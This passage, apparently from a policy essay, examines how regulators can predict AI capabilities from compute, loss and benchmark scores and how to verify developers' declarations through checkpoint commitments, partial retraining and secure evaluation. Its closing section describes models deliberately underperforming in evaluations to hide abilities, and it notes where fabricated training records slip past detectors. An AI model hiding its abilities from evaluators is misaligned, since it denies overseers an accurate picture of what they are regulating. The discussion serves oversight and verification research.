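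Comparing losses corrects most of this error. DeepSeek-V3's loss is only about 1% higher than Llama's, within the 3% that different tokenizers might explain. The official would therefore treat the two models as tied, which is much closer to the truth than a twelvefold difference.

Loss predicts some of Qwen's abilities better than others. Qwen's loss is 18% higher than Llama's, and it scores well below Llama on factual questions and everyday scenes, but it beats Llama on examinations and mathematics. Adding DeepSeek-V2, an older model with a loss of 0.606, makes the pattern clearer. On Natural Questions, HellaSwag and PIQA (a test of physical common sense), the four models rank exactly in order of loss. On MATH and MMLU-Pro, the rank correlation between loss and score is zero. Four models is a very small sample, but the pattern fits Huang and colleagues' finding that loss predicts scores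 less well when the text it is measured on is unlike the test.

### Predicting DeepSeek-V3's scores

To put numbers on these errors, suppose the official knows everything about Llama and Qwen but has only the declared figures for DeepSeek-V3. The simplest estimate comes from drawing a straight line through the two known models, with compute on a logarithmic scale, and reading off DeepSeek-V3's position:

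| Score to estimate | From compute | From loss | From a related test | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 66.0 | 82.0 | 80.7 (Natural Questions) | 82.9 |
| MATH | 57.3 | 49.3 | 55.5 (GSM8K) | 61.6 |

Using loss cuts the error on TriviaQA from 17 points to 1. On MATH, loss gives the worst of the three estimates, with an error of 12 points. The estimate from compute is closer, but only by accident. Qwen used less compute than Llama and scored higher on MATH, so the line implies that more compute makes a model worse at mathematics. The estimate from GSM8K is still off by 6 points, but it does place DeepSeek-V3 above both other models.

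In practice, a reader would use dozens of reference models and something like an observational scaling law. That would reduce the noise, but it wouldn't remove the cause of the error on MATH, which is probably the training data. DeepSeek says it increased the share of mathematics and programming in its data after DeepSeek-V2, which would improve mathematics scores a lot while barely changing loss on the Pile.

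Test results can mislead too. On MBPP, an older programming test, Qwen leads Llama by 72.6 to 68.4, but on LiveCodeBench, which uses recently published problems, Llama leads by 15.5 to 12.9. Qwen may have seen some of the MBPP problems during training, or Alibaba may have trained it on a lot of similar short exercises. Earlier Qwen models also stood out in the work of Huang and colleagues for scoring higher than their loss suggested. The official can't tell from the figures which explanation is right, but the mismatch between loss and scores is a good reason to run a newer test before trusting the old one.

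### Loss by type of text

The Pile dates from 2020 and is public, so any of these developers could have trained on parts of it. It also gives only one number per model. Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, avoided both problems by measuring 80 base models on 14 kinds of text published in July 2026. Two of the models are almost tied overall:

| Bits per byte | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
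| News | 0.641 | 0.689 |
| English fiction | 0.791 | 0.817 |
| Mathematics papers | 0.509 | 0.492 |
| Python code | 0.406 | 0.379 |
| Average of all 14 categories | 0.543 | 0.544 |

(Tan and colleagues report losses as a percentage of the text's original size. Multiplying by 0.08 gives bits per byte.)

The average suggests that the two models are equivalent, but the separate figures suggest that Llama is better at general prose and Qwen at technical work. The larger models' test scores showed the same split. Tan and colleagues also found that models with lower loss on technical text tended to score higher on MMLU. If DeepSeek had published separate losses for prose, mathematics and code, the official would probably have been less surprised by Qwen's mathematics scores.

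Even that might not have been enough. DeepSeek tested a change to its training method by training pairs of models on the same data. In each pair, one model had a small extra module that learned to predict one token further ahead, and DeepSeek removed the module after training:

| | Small model | Small model, extra module | Large model | Large model, extra module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per byte on the Pile | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.658 | 0.657 |
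| MMLU | 50.0 | 53.3 | 67.5 | 66.6 |
| GSM8K | 25.4 | 31.4 | 72.3 | 74.0 |
| HumanEval | 20.7 | 26.8 | 44.5 | 53.7 |

The module barely changed the loss, but it improved 16 of the 18 test scores that DeepSeek compared. Some of this must be noise, since DeepSeek seems to have trained each model only once and HumanEval has only 164 problems. Still, a reader who saw only compute and loss would have judged the two models in each pair identical, while tests on the checkpoints would have shown a difference.

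### Rankings after post-training

So far this concerns only base models. *SuperGPQA* (2025), a test of graduate-level knowledge in 285 disciplines, has scores for two of the same models before and after post-training:

| | Base model | After post-training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 34.3 | 40.8 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 25.2 | 43.1 | 17.9 |

After post-training, Qwen went from 9 points ahead of Llama to 2 points behind. An official trying to predict the stronger finished model would have picked correctly using the base models' loss on the Pile, but not using their test scores. A single reversal is only weak evidence in favour of loss. The base version of Qwen may have been better practised at answering exam questions, and post-training may then have taught Llama to do the same. Meta and Alibaba also post-trained their models differently, so we can't tell how much of the change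 was due to the base models.

Separating the two requires giving many base models the same post-training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* does this with chess, because even small models can learn it and a program can check every move. The researchers trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, fine-tuned them on lines of play that imitated reasoning, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A model was rewarded only if every move in its solution was correct.

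They summarised the results in one equation:

$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,(\log_{10} C_{\mathrm{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

R is the share of puzzles the model solves on its first try. L is its pre-training loss, N its number of parameters, T its number of pre-training tokens and C_RL the compute used for reinforcement learning. The curve f gives the expected score when C_RL equals a reference amount, C_ref, and g is the number of points gained with each tenfold increase in C_RL above C_ref. Models trained on more tokens had a higher g.

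Pre-training loss predicted the models' final ranking very well, with a rank correlation of magnitude 0.93 after a little reinforcement learning (10^16 FLOP) and 0.99 after a lot (10^20 FLOP). It was a worse guide to scores measured after fine-tuning but before reinforcement learning. In this experiment, then, the base model's loss became more informative with more post-training.

The equation takes C_RL as a separate input, so a declaration of total compute alone isn't enough. Suppose A's and B's base models are equally good and gain 5 points for every tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. If A uses 1% of its pre-training compute for reinforcement learning and B uses 20%, B's model ends up 6.5 points ahead, even though their compute totals differ by only 19%.

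The researchers repeated the experiment on mathematics with a 1-billion-parameter language model. They took 14 checkpoints between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens, finished each with a short learning-rate decay, and gave them all the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Lower loss again went with higher final scores. This is evidence for using decay branches, but weaker evidence for using loss as the predictor, because all the checkpoints came from one run and the number of tokens would also have predicted their order.

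The chess models varied in size, so that problem affects them less. But they learned from one kind of data with one recipe, their vocabulary had just 81 tokens, and chess requires no knowledge of the world. I'd therefore use these results to compare successive models from one developer. We don't yet know whether loss predicts the effect of post-training across unrelated developers, and the SuperGPQA reversal suggests that other things matter too.

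### Coverage

A base model should limit what reinforcement learning can achieve, because there is nothing to reward until the model produces a correct answer. Researchers call the probability that a base model gives to good answers its coverage. Qu (2026) reports in *Primitives and Paths* that Chen and colleagues showed theoretically in 2025 that coverage, and not cross-entropy alone, affects how well later training and repeated sampling work.

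Suppose a hard problem has one correct solution, 200 tokens long. A model that gives each token a probability of 0.98 will write that solution about 1.8% of the time, and one that gives each token 0.96 will write it about 0.03% of the time. With 16 attempts per problem, the chance of at least one success is about 25% at 0.98 and 0.5% at 0.96. The two losses differ by only about 0.02 nats per token. Real problems usually have many correct solutions, but small differences in loss can still become large differences in coverage over a long answer.

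Average loss on a general text may also miss these differences completely, because worked solutions are only a small part of it. Pass@k is a more direct measure of coverage. A model with a low pass@1 and a high pass@64 can already find the answers but rarely picks them first, and reinforcement learning is good at correcting that. (On problems with few possible answers, a high pass@64 can also come from lucky guesses, so someone should check a sample of the reasoning.)

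But a low pass@k doesn't mean a model is safe. Qu trained small models to carry out each step of an artificial task reliably. Some still didn't improve with reinforcement learning because they never produced a complete solution. They improved substantially after a modest amount of supervised training on complete solutions. A model that fails every attempt at a dangerous task may therefore need only a few good examples before reinforcement learning works. Testing the separate steps as well as the whole task would help an official identify such a model.

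### Pass@k before and after reinforcement learning

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied reinforcement learning directly to checkpoints from throughout the run. Checkpoints with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally also had a higher pass@k after it, on both GSM8K and MATH.

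This shows that pass@k predicts the *level* a model reaches, which is different from how much it improves. When Bansal and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the same text, it scored higher on MATH than the smaller model both before and after reinforcement learning, but gained no more. Adding 10 billion tokens of text heavy in mathematics and reasoning to the smaller model's training made its gain much larger. A developer's choice of data can therefore change how much post-training helps, which is another reason to declare what went into the last stages of pre-training.

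Low early scores can also be misleading. After 4 billion tokens, the model solved about 2% of GSM8K problems on its first try. Reinforcement learning raised this to about 18%, although at the earliest checkpoints some repeats of the experiment did not improve. An official who saw the 2% in a declaration might reasonably have concluded that the model couldn't do school mathematics.

### Scores from partway through post-training

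Declaring scores from after fine-tuning but before reinforcement learning would be risky, though developers might prefer these scores because they look better than the base model's. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models in many ways, applied reinforcement learning to each version, and checked which earlier measurements predicted the final ranking on seven mathematics tests. One set of experiments varied the amount of data and the number of repetitions, and another varied which examples the model saw.

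| Rank correlation with the final score | Llama, amount varied | Mistral, amount varied | Llama, examples varied | Mistral, examples varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 before reinforcement learning | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Pass@64 before reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Held-out loss | 0.94 | 0.90 | Not comparable | Not comparable |

Pass@1 was somewhat useful, but training choices that raised it did not always improve the final model. Repeating the same examples many times kept raising pass@1 while leaving the model less able to improve later. Training on short, easy examples had a similar effect. Extra fine-tuning of a Qwen model greatly improved its pass@1 but did not improve its final score.

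Held-out loss revealed the overfitting only when all the versions had been trained on the same kind of examples. When the examples differed, the losses weren't comparable, for the same reason that A's and B's losses on their own held-out text wouldn't be. Any declared score from the middle of post-training should be pass@64 or similar, and the rules should set the number of attempts.

### Which problems will improve

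Predicting a final score is easier than predicting what post-training will change. Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, examined these changes one problem at a time, using 18 post-trained versions of two 1.5-billion-parameter models. One of the two wasn't strictly a base model, because it had already been trained on another model's reasoning. Duan tested them on up to 1,532 competition mathematics problems and concentrated on those that the starting model rarely solved.

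Versions from different research groups improved on largely the same problems. Duan used this overlap to calculate how well a perfect predictor could do, then measured how much of the predictable variation could be explained in advance using signals such as the starting model's success rate, the probability it gave to a correct solution, and a larger model's success rate.

| | First starting model | Second starting model |
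|---|---|---|
| Share of predictable variation in gains explained | 30% | 24% |
| Share of predictable variation in final accuracy explained | 54% | 58% |
| Correlation with a new version's gains: best signal from the starting model | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Correlation with a new version's gains: one existing post-trained version | 0.52 | 0.34 |

Final accuracy is easier to predict because it includes the ability the model already had. This probably explains some of the good results above, since pass@k and loss were also used to predict final levels. Base-model figures can give an official a decent idea of whether a model will be generally strong, but not of whether post-training will let it solve a particular kind of problem that it now fails.

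An existing post-trained version of the same model was the best guide, but one developer's model is a poor guide to another's. Gains on the two starting models had a correlation of only 0.25. If developer A declares a post-trained checkpoint and developer B doesn't, the official learns little from A's checkpoint about where B's model will improve.

### Very long pre-training

In the chess experiments, longer pre-training helped at every model size within the range tested. But *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 1-billion-parameter model did worse after fine-tuning when it had been pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens than when it had been pre-trained on 2.3 trillion. The longer run would look better in a declaration of compute and base-model loss, even though it produced a worse finished model.

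That model had seen about 3,000 tokens per parameter, compared with 200 in the mathematics check above, about 38 for Developer A and 150 for Developer B. If the effect depends on this ratio, it probably doesn't matter much for A or B, but it could matter for small models that developers train for a very long time so that they are cheap to run.

### Gains outside the base model

Two finished models can share a base model and still have very different abilities. DeepSeek made R1-Zero, an experimental reasoning model, by applying reinforcement learning to the DeepSeek-V3 base model in the table above. According to Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, R1-Zero's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 training steps. The reinforcement learning took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. R1-Zero and DeepSeek's ordinary chat model would have identical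 base-model figures.

Epoch AI also compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, one of the first reasoning models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%. On the hardest problems in MATH, they scored 50% and 95%. Epoch AI's best guess is that o1 started from GPT-4o and that its reasoning training used less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed either. Some of the improvement also came from letting o1 compute for longer before answering.

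Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the term "non-model gains" for improvements that don't come from pre-training or standard post-training. They describe three main kinds:

- More computation per answer. One method of combining many attempts let a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model match larger reasoning models such as o3-mini.
- Tools and the software around a model. Google's Big Sleep, which connects a language model to a code browser and a debugger, found a previously unknown software vulnerability.
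- Restricted assets, such as classified data or specialised equipment. Nobody outside the organisation that holds them can easily measure the effect.

The figures in a declaration differ in which of these gains they can show:

| Source of the gain | Compute total | Base-model loss | Base-model tests | Finished-model tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better pre-training data | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
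| Learning from a stronger model during pre-training | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | Partly | No | Pass@k gives some indication | Yes |
| More computation per answer | No | No | Pass@k gives some indication | Up to the amount tested |
| Tools and surrounding software | No | No | No | Only those tested |
| Restricted assets | No | No | No | Only if the testers have them |

The second row shows an easily overlooked advantage of loss. DistilBERT, an early example of a small model trained to imitate a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of the training compute. A compute total that leaves out the larger model's training will make such a model look weaker than its loss and test scores do.

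Pass@k is useful for the fourth row when a user can easily check whether an answer works. Someone trying to break into a computer needs only one success and will know when it happens, so pass@64 may reflect the risk better than pass@1. Pass@k is much less informative for tasks where a wrong answer looks like a right one.

### When to declare the finished model

Developers should declare a finished checkpoint for every model whose base version passes the compute filter, before they release it or use it widely themselves. The R1-Zero and o1 examples show that even modest post-training can change mathematics scores so much that a base-model declaration is not enough. A developer that makes several finished models from one base should declare each one, but would need to report the base-model figures only once.

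The rules also have to say when a later update needs a new declaration. A fixed share of total compute would be a poor trigger, because the first few percent used for reinforcement learning may raise scores more than the next few. If scores rise steadily with every tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, as in the chess experiments, it makes more sense to require a new declaration each time that compute grows by a set multiple. If the multiple were three, developers would file a declaration for about every 2.4 points of improvement, at the 5 points per tenfold increase assumed earlier. The right multiple will depend on the test, and regulators could estimate it from open models.

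Some changes should trigger a new declaration regardless of how much compute they use. These include training aimed at a dangerous field, since targeted data had a large effect in Bansal and colleagues' experiments, and giving the model new tools that let it act in that field.

For the finished model, developers should declare test results instead of loss. They should report pass@1 and pass@64, with and without tools, at two or more limits on computation per answer. If the score is still rising at the highest limit, the official knows that users who allow more computation per answer could probably get better results.

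If a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can fine-tune the model, add tools and use more compute on each answer. The developer's finished checkpoint shows only what one course of post-training achieved, so the official should treat that model's declared scores as a minimum and give more weight to the base model's pass@k.

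## Checking that the declared figures are true

A developer may have reasons to misstate its figures in either direction. If it wants to avoid a regulator's attention or hide its lead from a rival state, it gains by making its model look weaker. It might leave out some compute, report too high a loss or declare an earlier checkpoint as the finished model. If it is selling a product or raising money, it gains by making the model look stronger. Publishing the declaration, rather than keeping it confidential, discourages both kinds of lie a little, since figures that reassure a regulator may put off customers.

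Exaggerated performance is easier to expose than understated performance. If Developer B claims a loss of 0.592 bits per byte, an evaluator can measure the model on new text and see whether it does that well. But any developer can make a good model worse, so a measured loss of 0.65 doesn't prove that B has nothing better. Regulators usually worry more about understatement.

### What chips and power can show

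Physical evidence can narrow the range of compute a developer could have used. Suppose that Developer A's records show 25 million chip-hours on chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second. At full speed, those chips would have performed 9 × 10^25 operations. At the typical 20% to 60% of peak speed, they would have performed between 1.8 × 10^25 and 5.4 × 10^25. A's declared figure of 3.6 × 10^25 is within that range, but so is a figure half as large.

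Power meters can narrow this range only roughly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, explains that there is no simple way to work out a chip's rate of computation from its power use, because the relationship depends on the type of calculation, the temperature and how often the chip moves data in and out of memory. An honest declaration can also differ from the amount of computation the chips performed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of a declared 10^25 FLOP for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25, because they repeated calculations to save memory.

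Chip counts and power use reveal little about loss, because training on carefully chosen text takes the same chips and power as training on spam. To check a declared loss, someone needs either the model's weights or a measurement they can trust.

### Checking the figures against each other

The cheapest check uses only the declaration and whatever chip records the official already has. Suppose A really used 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP and 15 trillion tokens, but declares half of each. It reports two genuine losses from decay branches, followed by its genuine final loss:

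| Declared compute | Declared tokens | Declared loss | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.875 trillion | 1.929 | |
| 9 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.75 trillion | 1.914 | 0.015 |
| 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP (final) | 7.5 trillion | 1.892 | 0.022 |

The declared compute matches the 6ND formula, since 400 billion parameters and 7.5 trillion tokens do give 1.8 × 10^25. The chip records are slightly suspicious because they imply that A's chips ran at 20% of peak speed, the bottom of the typical range.

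The losses are more suspicious. Suppose the official again knows from A's earlier models that each improvement should be 0.8 times the last. The expected final loss is then:

$$\hat{L}_3 = L_2 - 0.8\,(L_1-L_2) = 1.914 - 0.8\times 0.015 = 1.902$$

A declared 1.892, which is 0.010 lower. If each measurement has a standard deviation of 0.002, the gap between the expected and declared losses has a standard deviation of:

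$$0.002\times\sqrt{0.8^2+1.8^2+1^2}\approx 0.0044$$

The declared loss is therefore about 2.3 standard deviations too low. Noise alone would produce a gap this large in that direction only about 1% of the time. But A could have switched to better data near the end of training, which would be legitimate if A declared the switch. The official has good grounds to ask for more records, but not to accuse A of lying.

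This check depends only on the shape of the curve, so it would not reveal that every compute figure was too low by the same factor, whether through dishonesty or a different counting convention. The improvements would still shrink smoothly. Baker and colleagues list agreement with scaling laws as a possible check on a training record, but warn that these laws are imprecise and may hold only under limited conditions.

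More detailed records don't necessarily make false figures easier to detect. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, tested whether statistics from every training step could reveal runs that were partly fabricated. Given one fabricated run and one honest run, the three automatic detectors they tried rated the fabricated one as more unusual at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. An official can run consistency checks today with almost no effort, but a false declaration may still pass them.

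### Commitments made during training

A developer could invent a plausible series of checkpoint losses after training had ended. To make this harder, the rules can require the developer to send the regulator a cryptographic hash of each checkpoint file on the day it saves the file. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the file, and it reveals nothing useful about the weights. An evaluator who later receives the checkpoint can recalculate the hash and confirm that the file is the same.

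The developer can commit to its data in the same way. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposes recording hashes of the training data and a list of which data the model saw between checkpoints. A verifier can then examine one part of the run without seeing all the data.

Calculating fingerprints takes little compute, but the checkpoints themselves need a lot of storage. With the optimizer's state, a checkpoint takes roughly 14 bytes per parameter, or 5.6 terabytes for A's model, so a thousand would take 5.6 petabytes. Nguyen and colleagues propose a way to keep fewer. The developer combines the fingerprints from each stretch of training into one, using a Merkle tree, which lets a verifier check any one checkpoint without the others. After the developer has committed to the combined fingerprint, a random draw selects which checkpoints to keep,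 and the developer can delete the rest. In their experiments, this would have cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17, though they calculated the saving without building the ledger that would hold the commitments.

If the developer can see when the last segment has been drawn for checking, it knows that nobody will check the rest of the run. The draws must therefore stay hidden until the run is over, or each segment must have its own independent chance of selection.

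A commitment proves only that a file existed by a certain date. It takes further checks to show that the file is a working model and that the developer trained it as described.

### Measuring loss in a secure facility

An agreed evaluator can confirm a loss figure by running the developer's weights on the shared held-out set. Baker and colleagues propose a "trusted cluster" that both sides secure, to protect the weights and keep the held-out text secret. The evaluator supplies and operates the computers, while the developer supervises their use and controls what information leaves the building.

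Loss suits this arrangement well because the result is small. Reporting loss to three decimal places for 13 domains takes about 130 bits. A's weights take about 6.4 trillion bits, so the developer can release the result with little fear that it contains a useful part of the model.

The evaluator should first check that the weights match the fingerprint that A filed. It should then calculate the loss with its own program, and make sure that the model's probabilities add up to one and that the model can't see each token before predicting it. If it does all this, the resulting loss is trustworthy for those particular weights.

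This doesn't show what compute or data produced the weights, or whether A's product uses them. Scher and Thiergart note that developers often change a model between outside testing and release. They suggest comparing fingerprints of the tested and deployed versions, or repeating some tests through the public interface. For a declared base-model loss, the tested weights have to be compared with the weights that went into post-training.

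The main cost is the building and its security. Scher and Thiergart note that physical access can often replace advanced technology, for example by letting inspectors watch the developer run the evaluation. A domestic regulator with legal powers could start with such inspections. Rival states would probably need the trusted cluster, because each would suspect the other's hardware.

### Retraining part of the run

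An evaluator can also check how the developer produced the weights. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that developers keep a training transcript, which records the data, settings, random seed and saved checkpoints of a run. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, so the evaluator instead picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. For each pair, the evaluator trains from the earlier checkpoint on the recorded data and checks whether the result matches the later one.

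Nguyen and colleagues measure the mismatch like this:

$$e=\frac{\lVert \hat{w}-w'\rVert}{\lVert \hat{w}-w\rVert}$$

Here w is the starting weights, w′ is the end point the developer recorded, and ŵ is the end point the verifier reached. An exact match between w′ and ŵ gives e = 0. If the developer never trained the segment and recorded the same weights at both ends, e is 1.

If a share s of the segments is fabricated and the verifier retrains k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is at least:

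$$1-(1-s)^k$$

If 10% of a run is fabricated, retraining 29 segments gives a 95% chance of detecting it. With ten segments, the formula predicts that at most 35% of such runs would pass. In the experiments, 31% to 49% passed. Most of the excess seems to be due to chance in which segments were sampled, but one run passed because its sampled segment was only partly fabricated and the tolerance was loose.

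If a verifier divides A's run into 1,000 equal segments and retrains 29 of them, the retraining takes about 10^24 FLOP and costs roughly $0.7 million at the prices Heim and Koessler used. Retraining 29 of 10,000 segments would cost a tenth as much, but A would have to record ten times as many checkpoints.

Random sampling can easily miss problems in short but important stages such as Olmo 3's midtraining, which took less than 2% of the tokens. If a developer left such a stage out of its transcript, a check of 29 random segments would miss the omission about 62% of the time. Verifiers should therefore always retrain some segments near the end of the run too. They should also check that each segment ends with exactly the weights that start the next, and that the last one ends with the declared model. This check needs only the fingerprints and prevents a developer from presenting parts of different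 runs as one.

Honest segments don't always match exactly, because chips can add numbers in a slightly different order each time. For small image classifiers, Nguyen and colleagues had to set tolerances on e from 0.05 to 0.84, and about 3% of honest runs still failed this check. Their largest model had about 500,000 parameters, and A's model has some 800,000 times as many. Baker and colleagues say that a verifier may need the same kind of chips as the developer to reproduce a run closely enough.

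### Proof of training data

A match shows that the recorded data and settings lead to the recorded weights. Baker and colleagues call this *faithfulness*. They say a verifier also needs *uniqueness*, meaning that nobody could practically have produced the same record without doing the declared training.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed two tests of a developer's training record, as part of what they call "Proof-of-Training-Data". The developer commits to a random seed in advance, so it can't choose convenient starting weights or a convenient order for the data. The verifier also checks each checkpoint's loss on the latest batches in the record, which should be unusually low because a model temporarily does better on text it has just seen. In their experiments, these methods caught a wide variety of false records, including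 every kind known from earlier research. Baker and colleagues regard the methods as powerful defences but stress that researchers have done few experiments and could still find ways around them.

Reinforcement learning is a particular problem because the model often generates its own training data as it learns, so nobody can fix a random order for that data beforehand. Baker and colleagues say that this makes one of the best defences unusable. They suggest checking instead that the developer didn't generate the data in a way that would help it fake a record, but this idea still needs to be developed. Scher and Thiergart concentrate on pre-training and say that future agreements may need to focus on post-training or on the use of finished models. This gap is serious for reasoning models, because a regulator may be able to verify a base model's history and still have to rely on direct tests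 of the finished model.

### Attested and zero-knowledge evaluation

A developer could also run the evaluation on its own chips and use the hardware to certify the result. Some AI chips have a security feature called Confidential Computing, which encrypts data so that outsiders can't read it and allows only approved programs to use it. The chip then signs a statement containing the result and the fingerprints of the weights and the program. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has tried confidential safety evaluations of this kind with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

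This is only as trustworthy as the chip. In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart reported that the feature worked on only one Nvidia H100 at a time, but A's weights would fill at least ten. Security is the harder problem. Baker and colleagues cite a count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's versions of the technology. Replacing 4 million insecure AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

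Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, also expect that rival states would not accept existing commercial designs, partly because chipmakers rush products to market. They suggest developing a new design jointly, or passing everything through two security processors, one from each side, and shutting the device down if the processors disagree.

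In principle, a zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust the chip. This is a cryptographic proof that a model with a certain fingerprint has a certain loss on a certain text, which anyone can check without seeing the weights. (Scher and Thiergart mostly use "zero-knowledge" more loosely, for any arrangement that reveals only the answer, such as a trusted data centre.) Making such a proof takes far more computation than the evaluation, but loss takes relatively little computation to prove. If the proof took 10,000 times the evaluation's roughly 10^20 operations, it would still use only about 3% of A's training compute. The developer would have to see the text, though, so the holder couldn't treat it as secret afterwards.

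### How close the methods are to use

Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 how feasible various methods were and how long they would take to develop:

| Method | Feasibility | Development time |
|---|---|---|
| Developer reports its own evaluation results | High | Under 1 year |
| Developer keeps training transcripts | High | Under 1 year |
| Provably random starting weights | High | Under 1 year |
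| Proof that only one transcript fits the weights | Medium | 1–3 years |
| Attested check that two models are the same | Medium | 1–4 years |
| Retraining parts of a run | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Data centre that rival states both trust | Medium | 1–6 years |

These estimates are rough, and the shortest of the longer ones have already passed. *SciCheck* suggests that retraining is still far from routine in 2026, at least in published research. In 2025, Baker and colleagues expected that determined states could get around the hardware-based methods until researchers and engineers had made substantial progress. A domestic regulator could require commitments and transcripts now, so that verifiers can examine today's runs once better tools exist.

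### Underperforming and withheld models

Even a perfectly verified loss describes only the model that the evaluator received. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers, or the models themselves, might deliberately underperform in evaluations. Average loss is a poor way to detect this. Suppose a model conceals its knowledge of a subject that makes up 1% of the shared text, and its loss on that subject rises by 0.5 nats per token. The average rises by only 0.005, too little to distinguish two models reliably. Separate figures for each domain would help if one domain covered that subject. Evaluators could also fine-tune the model to see whether the ability quickly returns, but this requires more access than measuring loss. Scher and Thiergart think it may be impossible to prove that a sufficiently advanced model has shown everything it can do.

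The developer may also have a better model that it didn't declare. To rule this out, a regulator would have to account for how the developer used nearly all of its chips. Suppose a company uses 100 million chip-hours a year and the regulator can account for 90% of them. In the remaining 10 million chip-hours, chips running at 40% of peak speed could perform 1.4 × 10^25 operations, enough to train a second model above the EU's threshold.

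People may be a better source of evidence than chips here. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend private interviews with staff and protected channels for whistleblowers, neither of which requires new technology. They note that a developer could limit a secret project to a few loyal employees, and that this will get easier as AI takes over more of the research. Scher and Thiergart suggest that intelligence agencies look for signs that someone is using a more capable model. They expect this to work best when the model has visible economic or military effects, and less well when its owner uses it for AI research or cyber operations.
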